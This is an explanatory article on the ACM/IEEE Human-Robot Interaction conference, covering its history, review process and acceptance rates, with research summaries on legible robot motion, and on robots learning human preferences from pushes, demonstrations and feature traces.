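# The ACM/IEEE Conference on Human-Robot Interaction: Readable Motion, Learned Preferences and Trust

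## What is the HRI conference, and what counts as good evidence there?

The ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) is an annual academic conference on how people and robots interact. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, so a full paper at HRI counts as a finished, reviewed publication. HRI lists its sponsors as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) special interest groups on human-computer interaction (SIGCHI) and artificial intelligence (SIGAI), and the Robotics and Automation Society of the engineering body IEEE.

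The first HRI conference took place in Salt Lake City on 2 and 3 March 2006. The RO-MAN symposium had already run every year since 1992, but roboticists dominated it, according to HRI's history of the field, and most other gatherings were workshops or tracks inside larger conferences on robotics or AI. In 2001 two American funding agencies sponsored a workshop that brought several disciplines together, and some researchers date the field from it. The organisers of the 2006 meeting said they started it because the community had grown, its methods were varied, and its members wanted reviews from fellow specialists, according to HRI's page *1st Annual Conference on Human-Robot Interaction*. An expert on motion planning may be a poor judge of a psychology experiment, and vice versa.

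The conference has grown a lot since then, but its acceptance rate has hardly changed. The counts below come from SIGCHI's *HRI* page for the years up to 2018, Johal and Correia's *Submission data for 2023 CORE conference ranking process* for 2021 and 2023, and HRI's *Full Papers* page for 2025.

| Year | Full papers submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 140 | 41 | 29% |
| 2013 | 107 | 26 | 24% |
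| 2018 | 206 | 49 | 24% |
| 2021 | 184 | 42 | 23% |
| 2023 | 250 | 63 | 25% |
| 2025 | 400 | 100 | 25% |

Attendance rose from 147 in 2006 to 648 in 2018. The acceptance rates have one real outlier, 36% in 2008, when the proceedings count included long poster papers as well as talks.

Opinions differ on the conference's standing. Johal and Correia asked CORE, an Australasian body that ranks computing conferences, to give HRI its top grade, A*. CORE's committee gave it an A. The committee found the citation data strong but was unsure that HRI was broad enough, and some of the people it consulted thought HRI was narrower and less prestigious than CHI, the ACM's large conference on human-computer interaction.

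### How a paper gets in

A full paper has at most eight pages, excluding references. Review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. HRI's *Overview of Review Process* sets out the steps. A member of the programme committee, the primary area chair, recruits three outside experts to review the paper and summarises their main points of contention. The authors answer in a written rebuttal. The reviewers discuss the rebuttal and may change their scores. A second area chair reads the whole file to check that the paper was treated fairly. The committee then meets to decide. It discusses every paper whose scores crossed a threshold, and either area chair can put forward a paper that fell below it.

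In 2025, 400 papers went through this review process, which produced more than 1,200 outside reviews and 317 full rebuttals. The committee discussed 211 of the papers online over four days, and the conference accepted 100, so a paper that reached discussion had close to an even chance of acceptance.

Authors submit a full paper to one of five tracks, and the evidence it needs depends on the track. A User Studies paper must contribute knowledge gained from people. Its authors may use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants think is acting by itself, or they may use no physical robot at all. A Technical paper offers an algorithm, a mathematical model or a new component, and its authors can support it with a proof or a simulation. If they did not use a physical robot, they must explain what it would take to run their method on one. For Technical papers,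 a badly designed user study may be worse than none, according to HRI's 2027 call for papers. Authors support a Systems paper with the performance of a whole integrated system, and a Design paper with something like an end-user evaluation or a critical reflection on the design process. Theory papers need no user study.

In every track, authors who study human participants must describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, how the data were analysed, where the study took place and how autonomous the robot was. They must also report ethical approval or explain its absence. For 2026, HRI required authors to mark any AI-generated text that went beyond editing their own. For 2027, authors may use AI tools for writing without disclosing it, but they must describe in the methods section any use of generative AI in the research itself, including data generation and analysis.

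HRI's *Call for Participation* lists other ways onto the programme, so a reader who sees "published at HRI" may need to check which one applies. Late-breaking reports are short papers on early results, presented as posters and published in a companion volume, separate from the full papers. For the 2025 reports, HRI asked reviewers to fill in a brief questionnaire within ten days, a much lighter process than three reviews, a rebuttal and a committee. The alt.HRI papers are harder to spot because their authors speak in the same sessions as everyone else. Judging by their titles, many of the 2026 alt.HRI papers argue or provoke more than they measure. One was called "When Robots Should Break The Rules", and another dealt with online hostility to robots.

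The 2026 meeting, held in Edinburgh from 16 to 19 March, gives a fair idea of HRI's range. Researchers presented robot tutors in Tanzanian primary schools, an ethnography of restaurant robots in Japan, a brain-imaging study of why robots seem alive, work with trade unions on factory robots, and a wearable sensor that helps a feeding robot time each bite. One session was called "On Robot Deaths & Afterlives". HRI's *Schedule* lists 139 talks, 12 of them marked as alt.HRI, which leaves 127 full papers. Each speaker had eight minutes to present and two for questions. In its early years HRI ran a single track of talks that everyone could attend, but the Edinburgh meeting ran two sessions at a time. The next meeting is in Santa Clara, California, in 2027, with the theme "Innovative HRI".

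### Does the selection pick the better papers?

Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, has studied the conference itself for years. His *Reviewers’ scores do not predict impact* (2016) is a statistical analysis of HRI's papers, authors and citations. Using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, he found that reviewers' scores correctly predicted acceptance for 85.5% of papers. The scores had no significant correlation with the papers' later citations. Bartneck also found that 73% of authors had only ever submitted one paper, and that contributions from the United States outweighed those from all other countries.

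From 2006 to 2016, HRI accepted 373 of 1,494 full papers, almost exactly a quarter. Predicting "reject" every time would have been right about 75% of the time, so the 85.5% accuracy of predictions based on scores is an improvement of roughly ten percentage points. The score and the decision disagreed in about one case in seven. Those disagreements could be noise, or they could be the process working as intended, since a rebuttal or a committee discussion has no purpose if it can never overturn a score.

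Bartneck doubts that the committee meeting is worth its cost. In *Peer Review Review*, a comic talk that he later released as a podcast, Bartneck (2024) described comparing the ranking of papers before and after one such meeting. About 50 people had flown in, at an estimated cost of 200,000 for travel and hotels, and the meeting changed eight decisions, all on borderline papers. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a comedy routine, and the complaint about cost has lost much of its force because the 2025 committee met online. Still, the small number of changes fits the view that most of the sorting happens earlier.

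The lack of a correlation between review scores and citations is evidence against using scores to rank accepted papers, but it is little evidence about whether reviewers can tell a sound paper from a broken one. Accepted papers tend to have high, similar scores, which makes any correlation hard to detect. *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations*, a study of manuscripts under open peer review that included rejected ones, found a positive correlation, and also found that papers on which reviewers disagreed tended to gather more citations. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, because they track attention, and a paper can attract attention by being wrong. The safest conclusion is that acceptance at HRI shows that several specialists read a paper closely and found it good enough. The 25% acceptance rate does not show that the findings are true or that the rejected papers were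 bad.

### Common measures and complete reports

Since 2026 the conference has given a Test of Time Award to HRI papers that are at least ten years old and have had a lasting influence, according to HRI's *Test of Time Awards* page. The first two winners were the 2013 paper on legible robot motion by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, and "Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction", which Aaron Steinfeld and six co-authors presented at the first meeting in 2006.

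Steinfeld and his co-authors wanted a shared set of measures for robots that carry out tasks with people, so that researchers could compare results across laboratories. They sorted the tasks into navigation, perception, management (a person supervising one or more robots), manipulation and social interaction, and suggested measures for each. They also proposed measures that apply across tasks, covering the performance of the whole system, the robot and the human operator. The operator measures include workload and situation awareness, which is how well the person understands what is happening around the robot. One nominator wrote that most good papers affect a single part of the field and that this one "impacted the whole field".

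Shared measures are of little use if authors don't report whom they measured. *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?* (2023) reviewed the participants in studies published at HRI from 2006 to 2022. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the groups from which psychologists draw most of their participants.) Gaps in the papers limited the review. It found that some papers gave no information about participants, and others were vague even about how many there were, using phrases like "roughly" 100.

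*The RUSH Checklist* (Chandra, Seaborn and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Edinburgh meeting, offers a remedy in the form of a standard list of what a report of a user study should contain. The list was developed through a Delphi study, in which experts anonymously judge a draft over several rounds until their views settle. The initial draft was based on published literature. A recruitment notice, ISPR's *Call* (2024), was for people with more than five years in the field and described two online rounds of about half an hour each. Thirty-four experts took part. Their agreement is a good reason to think that the items are sensible, but it cannot show whether studies that follow the list are easier to replicate. In May 2026, Bagchi's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) sought readers for a longer guide, a draft IEEE recommended practice on human studies of some 65 to 70 pages, which covers study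 design and the handling of participants as well as reporting.

According to HRI's *Awards* list, the best theory-track paper that year compared a physical cobot (a robot built to work alongside people) with its virtual twin, a copy that participants meet in virtual reality. Martina Mara and three colleagues looked at how users perceived the two robots, at experimental effects and at what the studies cost. A virtual robot could reproduce an experimental effect even if people perceived it differently from the real one. For example, people might like the virtual robot less, but slowing down either robot might raise their comfort by the same amount. Researchers who could only afford the virtual version could then reliably test the effect of speed, but not how much people would like the finished machine.

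### Terms for the technical work

Much of the research on robot motion and on learning what people want uses a few mathematical ideas. A **trajectory** is the path a robot takes through space over time, usually written ξ (the Greek letter xi). A **feature** is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as its length or how high a cup rises above a table. A **cost function** turns the features into one number, where lower is better. In its most common form it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

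C(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each φ is a feature, and each w is the weight that sets how much that feature matters. Reversing the sign turns the rule into a **reward function**, where higher is better.

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to a spot 0.6 metres away. Each path has a penalty of 1.5 per metre of length plus 1 per metre of the cup's greatest height above the table, and the arm takes the path with the lowest total. A straight path with the cup 0.1 metres up has a penalty of 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 1. A path that lifts the cup to 0.5 metres halfway is 1 metre long and has a penalty of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the arm takes the straight path. For someone who wants the cup well clear of a laptop, the weight on height could be made negative enough that the raised path has the lower total.

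People do not always pick the cheapest option, because they slip, hurry or care about something the features leave out. The **noisy-rational model**, also called the Boltzmann model after a formula of the same shape in physics, allows for this. Better options are exponentially more likely, and worse ones remain possible:

P(ξ) = exp(−βC(ξ)) / Σ exp(−βC(ξ′))

The sum runs over all the available options ξ′, so the probabilities add to 1. β sets how reliably the person chooses lower-cost options. With β = 1 and the two paths above, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and exp(−2) is about 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73 for the path with a cost of 1 and 0.27 for the path with a cost of 2. At β = 0 the two paths are equally likely, and at β = 5 the lower-cost path has a probability above 99%. Only the difference in cost matters, so options with costs of 101 and 102 would give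 the same probabilities.

An observer can also use the model to infer a person's preference from a choice. Suppose the observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to prefer low paths, with the costs just given, or high ones, with the two costs swapped. The person then picks the low path. That choice has a probability of 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so the observer should now be 73% confident that the person prefers low paths. If the person makes the same choice again, independently, that confidence should rise to about 88%.

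## How can a robot's motion show what it is about to do?

People infer what someone wants from a movement that is still under way. If two people are clearing a table and one reaches towards a pair of bottles, the other guesses which bottle they will take and picks up something else. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) worked out how a robot arm could move to make that guess easier. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2026, and HRI reports that its nominators called it "a watershed moment in the history of Human-Robot Interaction".

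Dragan and her co-authors distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Roboticists had often assumed that if a robot moved as people expected, its intentions would also be clear. Similarly, people write a note for someone else more legibly than a diary, where a friend would expect their usual scrawl.

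With only one object on the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible. With two objects side by side, people still expect a direct reach, but for most of the motion the arm could be heading for either object. If the robot swings its arm out to one side, its goal becomes clearer but its path is less predictable.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

Suppose the robot's hand started at S and has got as far as Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for a goal G:

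P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved. The other term is harder to work out. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a journal article that combines two of their conference papers, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) treat it as the probability-weighted share of all trajectories from S to G that begin with the piece the observer has seen.

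The noisy-rational model supplies the weights, exp(−C), with its reliability setting at 1. Costs add up along a path, so the exponential splits into one factor for the part already travelled and another for the rest:

P(path so far | G) = exp(−C(S→Q)) × ∫ exp(−C(Q→G)) / ∫ exp(−C(S→G))

The integrals run over every possible path between the two points, which makes them very hard to compute for an arm with many joints. Laplace's method gives an approximation. Costlier paths are exponentially less likely, so the cheapest path and its near neighbours dominate each integral. If the cost is roughly quadratic, each integral is about a constant times exp(−V), where V is the cost of the cheapest path. The constants cancel, leaving

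P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q) − C(S→Q)) × P(G)

Here V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels too when the probabilities are scaled to add to 1. The probabilities then depend only on how much closer, in cost, the hand has come to each goal.

For example, suppose the cost is path length and the hand starts at (0, 0), with two equally likely goals at (−3, 4) and (3, 4), each 5 units away. The robot is reaching for the goal on the right. After moving one unit straight toward it, the hand is 4 units from that goal and 4.82 from the other. The weights are exp(5 − 4) = 2.72 and exp(5 − 4.82) = 1.20, so the goal on the right has a probability of about 0.69.

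If the hand moves one unit directly sideways instead, it is 4.47 units from the right-hand goal and 5.66 from the left. The weights are about 1.70 and 0.52, and the probability of the right-hand goal rises to about 0.77. The sideways step makes less progress towards the correct goal, but it takes the hand away from the wrong one. It also lengthens the whole path from 5 to about 5.47.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with G* as the true goal and T as the total time:

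legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when any motion reveals the goal. To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the most predictable one and repeatedly changes it in whatever direction raises the score. The arm begins to exaggerate its movement, as cartoon animators do, although nobody programmed it to. But if three goals stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend either way would suggest one of the other goals.

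With some cost functions, the exaggeration has no natural limit. The planner's usual cost function sums squared speed along the path, and with two goals, swinging further out always raises the legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost. At that cap, the planner in effect maximises legibility(ξ) − λC(ξ), where C(ξ) is the path's cost and λ sets the penalty for straying from the expected motion.

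### Could people read the motion?

The researchers recruited 432 people online to compare predictable and legible motion. Participants watched videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reached for one of two nearby objects along one of the two kinds of path. The human's head was out of shot so that their gaze could not reveal the goal.

To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the robot's goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75, against 5.73 for the predictable ones (p = .019). Guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The effect was small, with the type of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in scores.

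Other participants knew the goal in advance. They drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated on a seven-point scale how well the two matched. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. This difference was clear for the dot (p < .001) but did not appear for HERB.

The result for the human is harder to interpret. The 2013 paper reports p = 0.28, far above the usual 0.05 threshold, yet counts the result as support for the hypothesis. The 2014 journal version repeats both the number and the claim, but describes the overall support as partial. The number may be a misprint for 0.028, which would fit people's drawings, since they mostly expected the human to reach in a straight line. As printed, only the dot's result is statistically significant.

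After HERB's result, the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The formulas need a cost function that describes what the observer expects, but these five people did not share one.

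In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan looked at two remedies. A robot can learn the cost function from an observer's demonstrations, or it can show people its motion until they come to expect it. Early results suggested that the second remedy worked best when the motion was already fairly natural. Changing what observers expect also complicates legibility, because a path that stands out today may later look ordinary.

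### Too much exaggeration

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. They presented the paper at Robotics: Science and Systems rather than HRI, and the numbers here come from the 2014 journal article. They made seven paths for the moving dot, from a straight line to a very wide swing, by raising the cost limit in steps from 10 to 320. They had 297 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or gave incomplete answers.

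Scores rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected them to fall. For the widest swing, people either answered almost immediately or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

They then showed 90 more people only the first half of a path. People were more often right, and more confident, with the limit at 40 than with either the straight path or the widest swing. Participants were also more likely to think the widest swing was heading for neither object (p < .001). One confidence comparison has another odd p-value, 0.45, which the paper reports as significant. Its test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 before correction for multiple comparisons, so the 0.45 is probably a misprint.

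The formula cannot represent that "neither" answer because it divides all the probability among the listed goals and ignores how strange the path has been so far. The cost limit keeps the robot away from paths where this matters, but someone has to choose the limit.

### Working beside the robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (HRI 2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with a robot, which is very different from stopping a video. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with HERB. For each order, HERB reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients that matched the cup's colour. The sooner participants could tell which cup HERB was reaching for, the sooner they could start.

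Every participant worked with predictable, legible and functional motion, all of the same duration. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

On that order, people identified the cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion made no difference, as the theory predicts. Legible motion did not significantly reduce the total time for the task (p = .27). Some participants guessed the right cup early, then looked back at the robot to check. Still, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion.

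Functional motion did much worse than the other two, and one participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up. But the comparison was biased against functional motion, because the researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable of the two. In a follow-up, 16 people watched the motions online without a task, and about 70% of the time they chose the predictable one as closer to what they had imagined. The participants who did the task seem to have decided that the motion that helped them was the natural one. A questionnaire given after a joint task may therefore measure how useful a motion was more than how well it matched expectations.

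### When the observer is moving too

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on much more than where it is going. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested this with 45 people in a corridor two metres wide. The participants walked back and forth placing stickers on easels while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot used five control strategies in turn.

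Two of the strategies signalled which side the robot would pass on and adapted that choice to the person. One, Social Momentum, exaggerated whichever passing direction was emerging from the person's and robot's movements. The other steered towards a point to the left or right of the robot's destination. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot had settled on a comfortable gap, and how competent people thought the robot was.

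| What the robot signalled | Gap settled before closest approach | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted (offset point) | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

Signalling the robot's destination worked no better than giving no signal. In a corridor, the most legible path to the far end is also the most direct one, so the robot drove straight at people, and some complained that it ignored where they were. When the robot chose its passing side at random, it followed the local convention only about half the time, yet people still settled on a gap earlier than they did with no signal. An early signal seems to help even when the robot picks the less usual side.

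The researchers added the timing measure, though, only after a direct question about whether people could tell where the robot wanted to go had shown no significant differences. That question may have been a poor fit for a corridor, where everyone can see where the robot is going.

Another 45 people did the task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The gap settled 2.35 seconds before closest approach with Social Momentum and 0.81 seconds before with no signal. People also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal, but their ratings did not differ between strategies. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the data did not support this. A late-breaking report at HRI 2026 briefly describes both experiments, and the longer manuscript adds the timing analysis.

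### Showing what the robot thinks its user wants

Some robot arms share control with their user, who steers with a joystick while the arm guesses the goal and helps. If the arm takes the shortest path, the user may be unable to tell whether it has guessed correctly, and so keeps steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used legible motion to reveal the guess. At each moment, the system compares how likely a person would be to make each possible move if they were aiming for the guessed goal, and if they were aiming for the alternative most easily confused with it. It favours moves that are much more likely for the guessed goal, while still making progress towards that goal.

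In a simulation with 20 people and two nearby goals, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the system had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96% with moderately legible assistance and 99% with the strongest setting. Average ratings of collaboration rose from 4.25 out of 10 with ordinary assistance to about 7 with either legible setting, though some people found the strongest one too assertive.

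Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27%, but the average reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The intended users have limited movement, so the reduced effort could easily matter more to them than an extra second.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the arm is confident and wrong. Clear motion should help the user notice the mistake sooner. But the arm also takes more control as its confidence grows, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

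### Choosing how much to reveal

If legible motion takes longer and only helps in ambiguous scenes, a robot should be able to adjust how legible its motion is. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a planner that can do this. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path. The planner's legibility setting ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for a direct one, to 1 for the most legible.

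*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses automatically between expressive and efficient motion. The system draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the robot moves expressively. Otherwise, it takes the efficient route. This fits the tea-order result, where legible motion helped only when the cups were close together.

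Both groups scored their paths with geometric measures, such as distance from the wrong goal. Shi and colleagues tested only in simulation, without human participants, so their results show that the control changes the path but not that people understand it better. Dragan also warns in her thesis that legible motion has little advantage over predictable motion as scenes become more complex. Planners like these need in-person tests like the one in *Through the Clutter* (2024), which studied two legible planners on Baxter robots, with and without clutter.

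A robot can also use its motion to change what people do. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), the robot predicts its partner's goal, looks for a more efficient alternative and moves in a way that suggests it.

A robot can use the same mathematics to mislead observers. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned paths for a robot watched by several observers, some friendly and some hostile, each of whom sees only part of the scene. The planner tries to make the goal clear to the friendly observers and hide it from the hostile ones, considering only the part of the path that each can see. The robot can stay out of a hostile observer's view or head for a decoy first. In some layouts, misleading the observer while in view hides the goal better than staying out of view.

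The planner assumes that every observer reasons according to the 2013 formula. But the five people interviewed about HERB each expected something different, so a path that would fool an observer who followed the formula might not fool a real person, and a friendly observer might miss the signal.

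## How can a robot learn what a person wants?

A legible robot moves so that a person can infer its goal. In the reverse problem, the robot has to infer what the person wants. Dragan worked on this problem at the University of California, Berkeley, where she set up the InterACT Lab to develop algorithms for robots that work with and around people. She was also an investigator at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016 to make AI systems act in people's interests.

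Researchers in both groups observe that people are bad at writing down everything they want. An engineer might reward an arm for carrying a mug quickly and forget about the laptop underneath. If the arm is programmed to treat that reward as complete, it learns nothing when its owner shoves it away, but if it is programmed to treat the reward as unknown, it can use the shove as evidence of what the reward should have been. Demonstrations and comparisons can also serve as evidence, and researchers call the general method reward inference.

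They also published this work outside HRI. Their first paper on physical corrections appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in 2017, and related papers came out at AI conferences and in robotics journals.

### Learning from a push

Robots traditionally resisted a person's push and then went back to what they were doing. In the CoRL paper *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that the robot should instead change its plan for the rest of the task. Their user study suggested that a robot that learned from pushes did the task better and took less effort to correct.

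When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned trajectory ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push, which gives a corrected trajectory ξ_H. It then adds up the features along each one. Call the totals Φ(ξ_R) and Φ(ξ_H), and the weights θ. The noisy-rational model says that people tend to push towards cheaper trajectories, which the robot approximates as

P(ξ_H | θ) ≈ exp(−θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)])

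Taken alone, this formula would favour ever larger weights, so the robot also assumes that the true weights lie near its current estimate. The most probable weights are then

new θ = old θ − α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where α is the step size. If the push reduced a cost feature, the weight on that feature goes up.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its two cost features are the cup's height and tilt. The planned motion scores (0.8, 0.6). The owner presses the arm down, and the corrected motion scores (0.3, 0.5). With a step size of 1, the update raises the weight on height by 0.5 and the weight on tilt by 0.1. But the owner may have wanted only to lower the cup and may have changed the tilt by accident. If the push had accidentally increased the tilt instead, the update would have lowered the weight on tilt, and the robot might have spilled the next cup of coffee.

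Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues addressed this problem at HRI in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). Their robot assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature, and it updates only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to change. If accidental changes are small and equally likely in every feature, the best guess is the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on height still rises by 0.5 and the weight on tilt does not change. The features need comparable scales, because a height measured in centimetres would nearly always change by a larger number than a feature measured in metres.

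The restriction applies to each moment, not to the whole task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a later journal article, explains that the person can correct height now and tilt a second later. Someone who wants to change both at once has to push twice.

The researchers compared the two updates in a user study. According to the abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), people did better when they taught one feature at a time, especially on tasks where several features needed correcting. This is a little surprising, because updating everything at once should save the most time on those tasks. Presumably people spent much of the time this saved undoing changes they hadn't meant to make.

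### Too many similar options

The formula for a push compares the corrected trajectory only with the robot's plan. A robot that learns from whole demonstrations has to consider the many other routes the person could have taken, and the noisy-rational model has a flaw in this case.

There might be four equally good routes around a table, with three almost identical ones on the left and one on the right. The model gives each route a probability of 25%, so it predicts that people will go left 75% of the time. But people don't become more likely to go left because a programmer listed nearly the same route three times. Economists had already met this problem in models of how people choose between buses that differ only in colour.

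In *LESS is More*, presented at HRI in 2020, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues made similar routes share their probability. Their model divides each route's usual weight by its total similarity to all the routes, including itself. Suppose the three left-hand routes have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0 to the route on the right. Each left-hand route has a total similarity of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, so its weight falls from 1 to 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The right-hand route keeps its weight of 1. The left-hand routes together now have a probability of about 52%. If they were identical, it would be exactly 50%.

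The correction also changes what a robot infers. Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely possibilities: the person has no preference, or they consider the left-hand routes worse by 1 unit. If the person goes right, the robot becomes 66% confident under the ordinary model that they prefer the right, but only 59% confident if it treats the three left-hand routes as one. The ordinary model produces too much confidence because it counts those routes separately, which makes an indifferent person seem likely to go left.

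In a user study, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues showed that their model explained people's choices better. It also recovered rewards more accurately in small artificial environments where they knew the correct rewards. They then applied it to a seven-jointed arm that learned from people's demonstrations. Somebody still has to decide what makes two routes similar. For example, the robot may treat a route that passes in front of a sleeping dog as the same as one that passes behind it.

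### When the robot lacks the right feature

So far, the robot has had a feature for everything the person might care about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a CoRL paper by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), examines what happens when it doesn't. In one example, a woman pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and the push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants it near the table.

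To catch such mistakes, the robot asks whether there was an easier way to produce the same change. Let u be the person's push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot estimates how well its features explain the push as

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and ‖u‖² measures effort. Suppose height above the table is the only known feature, and the woman pushes three units sideways and one unit down. Her effort is 3² + 1² = 10. A push straight down would have had the same effect on height with an effort of 1, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. If she had pushed down by one unit and drifted only 0.2 units sideways, β̂ would have been 25.

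A low β̂ suggests that the person was correcting something the robot does not represent. The researchers collected sample pushes whose purpose they knew and used them to convert β̂ into a probability that a push is relevant. The less relevant the push seems, the less the robot learns from it. In a user study with a real robot arm, this method reduced unintended learning.

The robot in the example has avoided learning the wrong thing, but the woman still does not get what she wants. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), presented at HRI in 2021, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when none of its existing ones can explain a correction.

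The person teaches the robot a new feature with a **feature trace**. They guide the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to the edge of the desk. They don't have to give the feature a number. The robot assumes only that the feature's value falls along the way, so any two points on the trace make a comparison, and ten points provide 45. A neural network learns a function that fits these comparisons, and the robot adds the function to its features and works out how much weight to give it.

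The main alternative was to have the network learn the entire reward from demonstrations of the task. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a physical seven-jointed arm and in a user study run in a simulator. Feature traces required less data and produced rewards that carried over better to new situations. Each trace isolates one thing the person cares about instead of mixing everything together, as a demonstration does. But the person has to know what the robot is missing and be able to show it in a single sweep of the arm, which is easy for distance from a laptop and much harder for something like not making someone nervous.

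By 2024 these researchers were treating missing features as part of a wider problem. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, an HRI paper, Bobu, Peng and colleagues argued that a robot's representation of a task, meaning the aspects of it that the robot tracks, should match the person's. They defined the problem mathematically and used the definition to compare existing methods. A robot needs the right features before it learns how much weight to give each one, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

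### When a feature matters more

A feature on the robot's list may matter only some of the time. Few people mind a robot arm passing over a cold stove. If the robot learned to ignore the stove while the stove was off, it would have to learn a new reward once someone turned the stove on, even though the person's wish for safety had not changed.

At HRI 2026, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu presented a way to learn these effects separately. The details here come from an earlier version, *Context Matters* (2025). Their robot learns a **calibrated feature**, which is an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, adjusted to the situation. Every distance should get roughly the same value when the stove is off, but a small change in distance should make a big difference when it is on high.

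A person teaches the robot by comparing pairs of situations and saying in which one the robot better respects a given feature, or that there is no difference. The robot then learns how much weight to give each feature from the person's answers about which situation they prefer overall.

The researchers first tested this with simulated users and an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Their method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. The saving applies only to the second stage, because every method had already used at least 100 questions to learn its features. When context affected only one feature, the researchers also told their own method which one it was. When context affected all three features, that advantage disappeared and the gap narrowed, though their method still did better than the others.

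Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on its sharpness, and how far to keep its arm from a stove, depending on the heat. They answered 100 questions for each. Afterwards they inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature on a screen: the original and three calibrated with the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated all three calibrated versions above the original (p < .05). Using 50 answers gave better results than 25, but the ratings levelled off after 50.

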